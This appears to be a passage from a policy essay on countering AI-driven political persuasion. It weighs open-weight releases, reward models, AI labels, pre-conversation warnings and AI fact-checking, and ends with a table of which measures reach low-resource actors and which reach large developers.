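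The experiments suggest that developers should worry more about what they release alongside a model. With a reward model, the small Llama outperformed the untuned 405-billion-parameter one. Publishing a good reward model could therefore help low-resource actors more than publishing a model trained with fifty times the compute.

Restricting open weights would also remove their benefits. People can run open-weight models without sending private data to a company, and researchers can alter them in controlled ways, as they did when they tuned ten models identically to compare them. Persuasion alone is therefore a weak reason to keep a general-purpose model closed, though other dangers, such as help with hacking, may justify it.

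The Commission encourages developers to build identification and marking into their models. This would help honest companies comply with Article 50 when they use an open-weight model. It would do little against an operator who controls the parameters and can remove such behaviour through further training.

### Warnings and fact-checking by AI

Preparing the public doesn't require the operator's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning before they talked with a persuasive chatbot. The warning said that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). Also telling participants which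 side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

If a conversation would otherwise move opinion by 10 points, halving the effect removes 5 points. At the pooled slope, a developer would need about 1,400 times the training compute to add 5 points. The warning had no significant effect on trust in AI generally, so it did not seem to work by making people distrust everything a chatbot told them.

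Some of the resistance may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The warning also appeared just before the conversation, and people may stop noticing one they see every day. A warning about chatbots also offers little protection to someone who thinks they are talking with a person. AI labels could help by telling people when the warning applies, but a covert operator won't provide them.

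A warning may work less well when the argument is about facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling them in advance that it would try to persuade them reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points from a baseline of about 11, which was not a detectable change. The interval extends to a loss of 6.1 points, so the warning could have halved the effect. But if the estimate is about right, warnings could reduce political persuasion while leaving people open to good evidence against a false belief.

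AI can also deliver that evidence. *Just the Facts* tested several variations, and only telling the AI to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments clearly weakened the effect. Replies half as long worked about as well, which is useful for fact-checkers with impatient readers. Weak scaling also helps, because a fact-checking charity may not need the largest model to argue convincingly. Unlike a propagandist, who can tolerate errors, it does need an accurate model.

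Conversations with AI may help people only with the claims they discuss. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that these conversations reduced belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at recognising it. Fact-checkers therefore have to reach people again to correct each new falsehood, and they face the same low response rates as the people spreading it.

AI could help ordinary users answer misleading posts where other people are already reading them. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) tested tools that helped people write replies to vaccine-sceptical content. People were more willing to post their message when they thought AI had improved it. That could increase the number of replies, but willingness to post is not evidence that the replies change readers' minds.

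### Which actors each measure addresses

In the table, large developers are companies that might use their own models to influence people, and low-resource actors include those who run a small model privately.

| Measure | Low-resource actors | Large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | In law, but hard to enforce | Yes, if the harm is significant |
| AI label | Only if they comply, with little effect on persuasion | Yes, with little effect on persuasion |
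| Disclosure of persuasive purpose | Only if they are honest | Yes, if a law requires it and auditors check |
| Account suspension by AI companies | Only if they use a hosted model | No |
| Platform action against fake accounts | Yes, whatever model they use | No, since they have their own audience |
| Withholding conversation data and reward models | Yes, while alternatives are scarce | No, since they can make their own |
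| Withholding open weights | Future models only | No |
| Public warnings | Yes, if people suspect they are talking with AI | Yes |
| Fact-checking by AI | Yes, for claims it can reach in time | Yes, for claims it can reach in time |
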